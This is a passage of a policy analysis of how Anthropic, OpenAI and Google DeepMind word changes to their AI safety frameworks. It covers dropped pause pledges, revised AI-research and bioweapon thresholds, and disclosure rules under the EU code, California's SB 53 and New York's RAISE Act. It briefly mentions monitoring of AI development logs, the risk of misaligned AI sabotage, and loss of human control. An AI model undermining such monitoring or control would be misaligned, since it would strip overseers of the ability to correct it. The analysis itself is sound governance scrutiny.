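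"Activated" may overstate what happened. ASL-3 was a defined set of protections that Anthropic could switch on. For the AI research threshold, Anthropic has plans, some of which it had begun to carry out before November. They include logging all critical AI development work and using AI to search the logs for threats. According to Zinner, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

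This announcement is easy to confuse with another from the same month. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei delayed the initial training of the next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety and security standards the company had set for its next generation of models, and said no incident had prompted it.

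The determination bears on the dispute over the July rewording. A critic could suspect that Anthropic raised the threshold because it was about to reach it, and the margin was thin. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which reviewed the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July 15, one week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

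With a factor that close to two, the choice of baseline could determine whether the threshold was met, and Anthropic had just added a baseline that could only make the threshold harder to reach. But four months later, shortly before selling shares to the public, it declared the threshold met under the harder wording. That makes deliberate avoidance less likely, though the rewording may still have delayed the declaration.

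Outsiders cannot check the determination. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors reading the prospectus learned of it before people who follow the safety policy. The RSP may be reworded again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report on the early November filing, reported that the company was considering updating the RSP to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models.

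### "Clarify our focus on marginal risk"

OpenAI used "clarify" for a change that more plainly loosened a commitment. In item 11 of the log for version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, it wrote that it would "clarify our focus on marginal risk". Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what already exists. The argument is that a company reduces the total danger very little by restricting access to its own model if anyone can download a rival's that gives the same dangerous help.

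The beta version of OpenAI's framework limited releases regardless of what rivals did. Version 2 lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

The word "clarify" is misleading because the change gave OpenAI a new permission. Someone who had relied on the beta would have expected its safeguards to hold whatever other companies did, and "clarify" implies that they misunderstood it. The new rule also creates a bad incentive across the industry, since the least careful developer can give the others a reason to relax their safeguards.

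"Clarify" is not an accurate description of adding this rule, though OpenAI can fairly defend the rule itself. Its conditions are meaningful, particularly the duty to announce an adjustment, which makes it difficult to lower standards in secret. OpenAI also featured the new approach to competitors among the main points of its announcement post. The idea was not new in the industry, either. In a footnote to version 2.2, published a month later, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent measures. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation, but unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more protective than the competitor.

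### The "medium" level

The dispute over item 2 of OpenAI's log concerns its reason for dropping the "low" and "medium" levels. OpenAI said they were not "operationally involved" in its preparedness work, but the beta version allowed releases only up to "medium".

On a charitable reading, "medium or lower" after safeguards meant below High, and OpenAI dropped two labels that nobody needed to tell apart to apply that limit.

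The release rule no longer includes the beta's ceiling, and OpenAI may now release a High model if it judges the safeguards sufficient. The best argument for this change appears seven items later, in item 9, where OpenAI rejects the tests of safeguarded models on which the ceiling relied. The ceiling offers little protection if refusals alone can bring a model under it. Examining each safeguard separately is probably a harder test to pass than testing the safeguarded model.

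Items 2 and 9 together therefore give reasonable grounds for replacing the release rule, but OpenAI never made that argument in the log, because neither item mentions the rule. Only readers who know the beta can see that the items are connected. They can also see the drawback, which is that version 2 replaces a fixed ceiling that outsiders could hold OpenAI to with the company's judgement that its safeguards are good enough.

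### A test for a fair label

Disputes about whether a change is "minor" are rarely settled, because the answer depends on what a reader cares about. It is easier to agree on whether a change loosened or tightened a commitment, so a fair test of a change note is whether someone who reads only the note could tell which happened. A company can call a loosening minor and still pass this test if the note makes clear that the rule now requires less.

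| Change | Company's description | Direction | Clear from the note alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.1, promise to define tests in advance | Web page: "minor updates"; log: "decided not to maintain" it | Looser | Only in the log |
| RSP 2.2, insiders | "Minor revision" | Looser | Yes |
| RSP 3.1, AI research threshold | Web page: "clearer definition"; log: "mostly clarificatory" | Mixed | No |
| RSP 3.1, internal feedback | Log: "how we use" it | Unstated | No |
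| RSP 3.4, AI research threshold | "Revises" | Looser | Yes, from the example |
| Preparedness Framework 2, item 2 | Levels not "operationally involved" | Disputed | No |
| Preparedness Framework 2, item 9 | "Clarify" | Probably tighter | Yes |
| Preparedness Framework 2, item 11 | "Clarify" | Looser | Not from the label |

A reader can tell from the version 2.2 entry on Anthropic's web page that the change loosens a commitment, but would underestimate how many employees it might affect, because the entry doesn't explain that "sophisticated" refers to access. The version 3.4 note uses a neutral verb, but its worked example makes the direction of the change clear.

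The word "clarify" doesn't reliably indicate whether a change loosens a commitment. OpenAI used it for a new permission in item 11 and for what was probably a stricter method in item 9. Some of Anthropic's "clarificatory" edits in April made the AI research threshold easier to declare. Readers who skip items described this way will miss real changes.

The test does not suit every revision. When a company replaces one kind of rule with another, as OpenAI did with its release limit, the change may be neither simply looser nor simply stricter. A fair note would then give the old rule and explain what the company thinks it gained and lost. Most of the failures above could have been fixed with a much shorter explanation. For item 11, OpenAI could have written that it may now lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

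## Reasons given outside the change log

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP is the largest revision of any of the three frameworks, but its log entry contains no reasons, only a link. Explanations for the rewrite appear in the linked post, a longer personal post by the employee who led the work, and outsiders' analyses, and these accounts don't fully agree.

### The announcement of version 3.0

In the linked post, Anthropic starts with what it had hoped the first RSP would achieve. The policy tied stricter safeguards to capability thresholds, which Anthropic hoped would force its own teams to build the safeguards in time and encourage rivals to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments evidence to act on. Anthropic knew that a single company might be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place alone, and it counted on government help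 by the time it needed them.

Anthropic thinks some of this worked. It says the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and that it put the standard into practice at reasonable cost. It also credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight months.

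Anthropic gives three reasons for the rewrite. One is that the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests aren't good enough to show that it is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company took precautions anyway, but found that its uncertainty was a weak basis for asking others to act.

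The second reason is that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness and growth first. The third is that a company acting alone might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites RAND's highest security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also says it decided against defining the next two safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

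The post does not contain the word "pause". In version 2.2, Anthropic called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. In the post, Anthropic describes the new policy as having "more realistic unilateral commitments", and readers who don't know the old text could miss that the earlier promise is gone.

The introduction to version 3.0 is clearer. Anthropic writes that its previous policy committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that the new approach is a change. It says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, and argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the world could become less safe because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. However, the introduction mentions pausing only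 in the case of a hypothetical developer, so readers have to infer that Anthropic's own pledge to pause has ended.

The change log's entry for version 2.0 includes the assurance that Anthropic was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic left this in place when it wrote the entry for version 3.0, and it is still there in version 3.4. Someone who read the whole log would find the commitment affirmed in 2024 and nothing to indicate that it had ended.

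### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 according to GovAI, published his own explanation the same day as the policy. He stressed that the views were his and not Anthropic's. He was much blunter about the pause. GovAI quotes him as saying that the biggest change in the new version was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

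"Implied" is open to dispute, since version 2.2 stated the commitment outright. But GovAI traces how an exception to the commitment grew. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also allowed this if any developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. None of the eleven items in the log for version 2.0, Anthropic's most detailed entry, covers this change, which did the most to make the pledge conditional.

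Anthropic's post lists the political climate as one of three causes of the revision. Karnofsky, however, wrote that hopes of sufficient regulation had faded some time earlier and had not prompted the revision, which he saw mainly as a way to correct design flaws.

One flaw was that the old policy set goals nobody could reach. Karnofsky thought that public targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and that the filters required for ASL-3 were a good example. The next level was widely understood to require protection against theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach that level within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make ordinary improvements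 and hope the requirement did not apply soon.

The other flaw was in risk assessment. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to stop or slow down. Karnofsky said he had felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions.

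This is the most valuable disclosure in any of the accounts of version 3.0, because it reflects badly on the reliability of Anthropic's earlier assessments. It also helps explain a notice that Anthropic posted on its policy page on February 10, two weeks before the rewrite. The company had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case identifying the most immediate misalignment risks and explaining how it had dealt with them.

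Version 3.0 removed the threshold and, as GovAI points out, the commitment to produce that case. Anthropic's announcement used biology to illustrate the problem of ambiguous thresholds and did not mention AI research. Readers could connect the two only by scrolling down the policy page.

Karnofsky wrote that he had never wanted such policies to make careful companies slow down alone while others carried on. He argued that some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity, not a warning. Anthropic's post describes safeguards that are hard to meet without collective action but does not mention that a rival might overtake the company. The policy's introduction does raise that prospect, but says the situation "has not yet arisen".

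Karnofsky's post also helps explain a smaller revision, the change in version 2.2 that took certain insiders out of the ASL-3 security standard. He recalled that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing model weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover sophisticated insiders. He didn't mention the amendment, but his account suggests that it settled this disagreement and that Anthropic would have struggled to meet the stricter reading.

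In version 3.2, Anthropic let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports. Nine weeks earlier, Karnofsky had written that the bar for compulsory reviews should ideally have been lower, and that it was high partly because the team had lacked time to refine it. He also wanted to gain experience with reviews before lowering the bar, because a reviewer with access to secret material could make criticisms that the company would find hard to answer publicly.

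### Honest limits or broken promises

GovAI's analysts, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. Unlike Anthropic's post, their analysis states in its summary that the company dropped its pause commitment. By their account, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, and now begins with weaker ones that it will strengthen if rivals adopt stronger safeguards or if it has a clear lead. They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

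Williams and Freund thought Anthropic had three options. The first was to keep the pledge and pause, which would have meant falling behind. The second was to keep the pledge and use the exception in the footnote, which would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. The third was to drop the pledge, explain why and offer something in return. They preferred the third because they thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

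Williams and Freund also argued that the pledge had made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that a report admitting the risk is too high won't cause as much alarm as a pause. They worried that other companies might cite the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without offering more transparency. The rewrite OpenAI has announced will be an early test of that. They also thought Anthropic's own argument implied that it should campaign harder for regulation, and they suggested promises it could have made alone without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models.

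thezvi put more weight on the people who had relied on the old pledge when they made important decisions. For them, it does not help that the company was candid in February 2026 if they acted on its word in 2024. The Indian Express treated the change mainly as a response to competition.

The argument from honesty is persuasive as a defence of the new policy but less so as a defence of the announcement, because a company that drops a promise in order to be honest about its limits should name the promise. Karnofsky named it the same day in a post aimed at a small, well-informed audience, and Anthropic could have done so in the log with one sentence.

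GovAI also found that Anthropic's new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. Anthropic did not explain the change, and neither its announcement nor Karnofsky's post discusses it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but that is a guess.

### The weapons threshold in version 3.3

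Version 3.3 took effect on May 26, 2026. Anthropic's notes on the revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons contain only the phrase about tracking the threat model, so readers have to compare the old and new texts to find out what changed.

In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make or obtain and then use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Under the newer wording, which appears in version 3.4, a model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons. A well-funded team must be able to use the model to do the whole job, from design to release, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. The log entry for version 3.4 lists no further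 change to this threshold.

According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top programmes, the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19.

So the required capability went up and the required harm came down. The invented cases below show how the two wordings differ.

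| Case | Version 3.0 | Newer wording |
|---|---|---|
| The model speeds up a team's work on a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a top specialist | Crossed, if the help is significant | Not crossed |
| The model replaces the specialist throughout, for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19 | Not crossed | Crossed |
| The model replaces the specialist in designing a far worse weapon, but not in spreading it | Crossed | Probably not crossed |
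| The model replaces the specialist throughout, for a far worse weapon | Crossed | Crossed |

On balance, the revision probably made the threshold harder to cross. A model is likely to give experts significant help well before it can replace a leading specialist at every stage, so the first case in the table should arise before the second. The 2023 baseline has the opposite effect, because it stops the threshold from rising as AI tools improve. thezvi (2026) also describes the new wording as narrower in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August Risk Report. He accepts that replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that route.

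A plausible reason for the change is that "significantly help" is hard to test, and whether a model can do a specialist's job is a more definite question. Anthropic had already said in February that its biology tests could neither establish nor rule out danger. But that reason is inferred, because Anthropic did not give it in either change note.

Crossing the threshold matters less than it would have under the old policy, since it does not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company promises to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy recommendations with governments. These promises are the same in versions 3.0 and 3.4. Anthropic must also state in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has crossed the threshold, so a narrower definition affects what it tells the public.

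In May, readers could see the new wording in the redline, but not the reasons for it. The August Risk Report has a section on changes to the policy, but Anthropic published it 80 days after version 3.3 took effect. Until then, the only reason in the version's change notes was the phrase about the threat model.

The other two changes in version 3.3 are minor by comparison. Anthropic wrote that it "refines" its approach to updates on individual models between Risk Reports, but did not say whether it would publish more or fewer of them. The third item, "minor terminology changes", probably includes a renamed heading, which was "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4. The description under the heading stayed the same, so only the terminology changed.

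### What Risk Reports add

A change log covers only the text of a policy. Since version 3.0, Anthropic has also promised to describe in its Risk Reports any noteworthy departures from the protections it had previously described. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that the filters had been off in the contractor chats for eleven months. The Next Web considered this more serious than the findings that led most of the coverage. Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from the filters for trusted users, so the episode was not necessarily a breach, but someone who read only the change log would not have learned of it.

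A later report can also correct an earlier one. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "very low". In August, it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

### The lapses of 2024

When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it added a statement headed "Learning from Experience" to its policy page. In it, Anthropic said it had reviewed its first year under the policy and found four cases in which it fell short of the letter of its rules.

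Anthropic had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and said the extra time had produced better tests. It linked this lapse to two changes in version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined the interval between evaluations more clearly and extended it to six months.

Anthropic also replaced the placeholder tests of a model's ability to work on its own with tests it thought were better. On one reading of the old policy, it should have updated the policy first. It removed the ambiguity from the text and said it intended to clarify such passages proactively in future.

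Some evaluations had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this was unlikely to have made it substantially underestimate the models. It began tracking such gaps systematically but did not link the lapse to a new rule.

Finally, the company had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the sixfold safety buffer that the old policy called for. Its methods could not give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It updated the policy to note this, and conceded that it might need numerical predictions in future if capabilities stopped improving as smoothly as they had so far.

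Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policy needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking its compliance.

The statement adds context missing from some entries in the log for version 2.0. In the log, Anthropic argues well for a longer interval and against a fixed buffer, but it disclosed only on the web page that it had just missed the deadline and had not met the buffer requirement in one area. The log's item on the old 1% rule for drawing out a model's abilities also gives no hint that some of the tests had been weak in that respect.

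After three of the four lapses, Anthropic changed the rule it had broken rather than its conduct. That may have been right each time, but a three-day delay is hardly a reason to double an interval to six months. The case for the longer interval depends on the quality of the tests, and it would have been just as strong if Anthropic had met the deadline.

Anthropic still deserves credit for the admission, because outsiders would have had trouble discovering most of these lapses and the company could have presented version 2.0 purely as an improvement. However, it put the statement at the end of a long web page entry about future safeguards, where few people looking for the policy changes would have seen it.

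### What remains unstated

None of these accounts gives a full history of a decision. The table shows what Anthropic and Karnofsky disclosed in the log, on the policy page and in the posts on version 3.0 about how each revision came about.

| Question | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pushed for the change? | Not stated | Karnofsky, from February 2025 | Not stated |
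| Which options did the company reject? | Not stated | Easy definitions of higher safety levels; keeping the old policy until the exception applied | Not stated |
| Did staff object? | Not stated | Some questioned whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments | Not stated |
| What did the board and the Trust advise? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Nearly all the information on version 3.0 comes from Karnofsky. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. Karnofsky held neither role, but he had advised the officer, and he wrote that he had pushed for the revision for about a year. The formal procedure therefore shows who had to approve a change but not where it came from.

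He also discussed drafting the new policy but holding it back until Anthropic needed to use the exception, and wrote that this would not obviously have been wrong. He rejected it because staff would have had to work towards two incompatible plans. He also feared that using the exception would alarm nobody and would teach other companies that they could drop their commitments as soon as these became inconvenient.

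He said less about disagreement. He reported a fair amount of discussion inside the company about the Roadmap, and many questions from people who had seen drafts, but he didn't say whether anyone senior opposed the change. Outsiders also can't tell whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to act as an independent check, had reservations, because they don't have access to its advice.

### What a later account can prove about motives

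A published explanation shows that the company was willing to defend a reason in public, but not that the reason decided the matter. The people who made the decision usually write the explanation afterwards, and they have an interest in how the decision looks. Several reasons may also be true at once, and the company can choose which to put first. Anthropic and Karnofsky gave different weight to politics on the same day, and outsiders can't tell which account better describes the board's thinking.

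An admission that embarrasses the company, such as the four lapses or the pressure on risk assessments, is more credible than a claim that a new rule is more practical. A company would make that claim whether it had found a better rule or wanted to escape an inconvenient one, so readers can't use it to tell which is true.

The notice about Claude Opus 4.6 could raise the suspicion that Anthropic rewrote its policy because a model was about to cross a threshold. That suspicion is weaker if Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the notice, though the approaching threshold may still have affected when the board approved the rewrite. Karnofsky is the only source for that date.

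A stated reason may also imply predictions that outsiders can check. Karnofsky expected Anthropic to find it easier to be honest about risk once a bad assessment no longer forced it to stop. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its risk rating and disclosed an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best public one, which fits that prediction. thezvi, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote that he had been wrong, because the company was revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic might have had to raise the rating under any policy after the incidents it cited.

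thezvi made a prediction of his own in the same review. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line. He doesn't think rules should never become more lenient, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a model is about to cross one.

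To test that prediction, outsiders would need to know how close Anthropic thought its models were to the old threshold on the day it adopted the new one. The May log entry for version 3.3 doesn't include that, and an explanation written afterward isn't enough for the test.

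## What the law requires a change note to say

Three sets of rules cover how an AI developer must explain a revision of its safety framework: a European code of practice that companies sign voluntarily, California's SB 53 (in force since January 1, 2026), and New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 1, 2027). The European code requires the fullest note but lets a company keep it from the public. The two state laws require a public explanation, but only of "material" changes, and neither law defines "material." OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to comply with the rules, so the duties may not apply to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's RSP.

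### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code is voluntary, and 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it.

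In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), Measure 1.3 of the safety and security chapter requires a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. The measure applies to "any update", so on a literal reading even a corrected link needs an entry.

The duty to include a changelog is easy to miss. The August 2025 version of METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample for developers based mainly on the code, had a section on updates but no changelog. The November version added one.

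Companies must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to believe that events have materially undermined the framework or their compliance with it. A serious incident involving a similar model could be such a reason. The assessment must record any cases in which the company did not follow its framework and explain why. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed four such lapses on its policy page in 2024. The code's measure on publication does not cover these assessments.

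The requirement to publish updates is weak. A company must give the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, unredacted access to each update within five business days of approving it internally. It must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues don't specify whether the summary must include the changelog, so a company could explain a loosened rule to the regulator in detail and publish the new text without explanation.

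Since the code is voluntary, breaking it is not in itself an offence, and following it does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the AI Act. The Commission enforces the Act and, since August 2, 2026, has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The Act also provides for fines. A missing changelog entry would probably matter most as evidence that a company was managing its risks badly.

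### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must "clearly and conspicuously publish" the new text and a justification for the change within 30 days.

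The readers are therefore the public, who are entitled to less than the AI Office is. California requires a company to give a reason for the change, but does not require a list of changes, a version number or the old wording. A company can hardly justify a change without identifying it, but one that altered ten rules might try to justify all the changes in a single paragraph.

The 30-day window is also a weakness. The clause doesn't stop a company from applying a new rule before publishing it, so a looser rule could be in effect for weeks before outsiders knew of it. Anthropic's promise to publish each version of the RSP on or before the day it takes effect is stricter.

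The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law does not define "material modification". The company therefore makes the first judgement about whether a change to its framework is material. The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has changed substantially, but not how it decides that the framework itself has. The term is unlikely to be defined soon, because California's Department of Technology must review only three of the law's definitions each year, and "material modification" is not one of them.

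Most people would agree that deleting a threshold is material and that fixing a typo is not. Changes like Anthropic's exclusion of more insiders from its security standard in 2025 are harder to classify. The company called that change minor, and Greenblatt did not. A company that sincerely thinks such a change is minor would conclude that it does not have to give the public a justification, although outsiders most need one when a change's importance is disputed.

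Only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. The penalty also applies if a company fails to comply with its own framework, which gives companies a reason to loosen a rule before they break it. They must publish a justification for the change, so the public can at least see when they do this.

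Another clause, which may matter more for candour, bars a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. The clause doesn't mention frameworks, so it could apply to a change note on any safety document. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. A company that had described a loosened rule as a clarification could reply that it had honestly read the old rule as already allowing what the new one allows.

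The law also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General. They are probably the most likely source of information about a revised framework that a company has not published.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York copied California's rule on revisions almost word for word. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a large frontier developer that makes a material modification must publish the modified framework and a justification within thirty days. Like California's law, the act does not define "material modification". The act amended an earlier version of the RAISE Act and, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, became law on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the earlier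 version called the required document a "safety and security protocol".

New York's RAISE Act requires companies to review their frameworks every year and update them "as appropriate", so a company may review its framework and change nothing. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* makes the Act sound stricter than it is by telling companies that they must update their frameworks every year.

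New York goes further than California in two respects. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each required subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. A more detailed framework gives readers more to compare when it changes. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law, and the Act's section on rulemaking may eventually allow the state to define "material".

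IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, the Attorney General brings the case. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the original limits were ten times higher. Both state laws remain in force unless Congress or the courts act, but Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

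| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes | Any update | Material modifications, undefined | Material modifications, undefined |
| What the note must contain | How and why, version number, date | A justification, with the new text | A justification, with the new text |
| Who receives it | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The public | The public |
| Deadline | Five business days after internal approval | 30 days | 30 days |
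| Consequence of a breach | None under the code itself; the Commission enforces the AI Act | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

### Which document the duty covers

The introduction to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies the document as the company's frontier AI framework under California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. The word "summary" implies that OpenAI has a fuller text for the EU code, and the code's changelog rule would apply to that text. The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, sets out OpenAI's own approach, including where it goes beyond current legal requirements.

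OpenAI's promise about revising its Frontier Governance Framework draws on both sets of rules. The company says it will record "changes and justifications" in a changelog, which resembles the European "how and why", and publish it within 30 days, the Californian deadline. But the promise covers only material updates, which OpenAI doesn't define either. It had no reason to write an entry in July 2026, when it replaced a link in the framework to an article about teenagers.

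The promise does not extend to the Preparedness Framework, from which OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025. The Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference, though OpenAI calls its approach there exploratory and has set no capability tiers for it. If OpenAI now dropped harmful manipulation from that framework, it would almost certainly have to publish a justification. By OpenAI's own account of the two documents, it could have dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework without one.

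The upper two cybersecurity tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document, closely match the High and Critical thresholds in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI changes those thresholds in the rewrite it announced in August 2026, it will have to update the legal document too or leave the two inconsistent. Updating the legal document should produce a public changelog, and readers may learn more from it than from any note on the Preparedness Framework.

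Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (December 19, 2025) introduced the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks under SB 53. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out such plans, and that they covered cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system.

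Two months later Anthropic dropped nuclear risks and cyber operations from the RSP without explanation. If the compliance framework still covered both risks, California's rule would not have required a reason, because the rule applies to that framework, which had not changed. A reason might have been required if the compliance framework relies on the RSP for some of its rules.

Google DeepMind does not present version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework as a compliance document, but one passage uses nearly the same wording as the code. In it, the company promises an earlier review if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the adequacy of the framework, or its adherence to it, "has been materially undermined". This suggests that whoever drafted the passage knew the code, but it doesn't settle whether Google relies on this framework in California. If Google has no other framework on its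 website, this has to be the one.

Courts may not accept a company's choice of which document counts as its framework. California defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The Preparedness Framework and the RSP both fit that description, and OpenAI writes that its two frameworks "together" describe its practices. A court could conclude that a material change to the Preparedness Framework or the RSP needs a justification. But the law requires a developer to publish "a" framework, which OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and it does not forbid them from publishing other safety policies.

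There is a reasonable case for keeping the documents separate. A company can be fined for breaking any promise in its legal framework, so with only one document it would be tempted to remove anything ambitious. OpenAI can use a separate Preparedness Framework to try out rules stricter than the law requires. But a company may then be able to revise, without explanation, the framework that journalists and researchers follow most closely.

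### Google DeepMind's list and "how and why"

The code's standard is still a useful test for a public change note on any document. Google DeepMind's list for version 3.1 meets the standard's formal requirements because it has a version number and a date.

The list adequately describes how the framework changed where the company added something, such as the tracked capability levels, but does so poorly where the company loosened something, such as the conditions for reassessing a released model. Only one of the six lines, the one on security, gives a reason why the framework changed.

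Google DeepMind explains the purpose of the tracked levels in the body of the framework and in its updated post, and some changes, such as adding a glossary, need little defence. But the company does not explain in its list of changes why it merged misalignment with AI research, or why it now has more discretion over reassessments.

Samwald and colleagues do not say whether each change needs its own reason, so how much explanation the code requires is open to argument. They do say that the level of detail should be proportionate to the risk, and that companies should read the code in light of its purpose. On that reading, adding a glossary needs only a line, while a change to when a company reassesses a dangerous model needs a proper explanation. The list gives too little explanation of the most important changes.

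Google may have given the AI Office a fuller changelog, and the code allows Google to publish less, so that is not proof of a breach.

### Timing and enforcement

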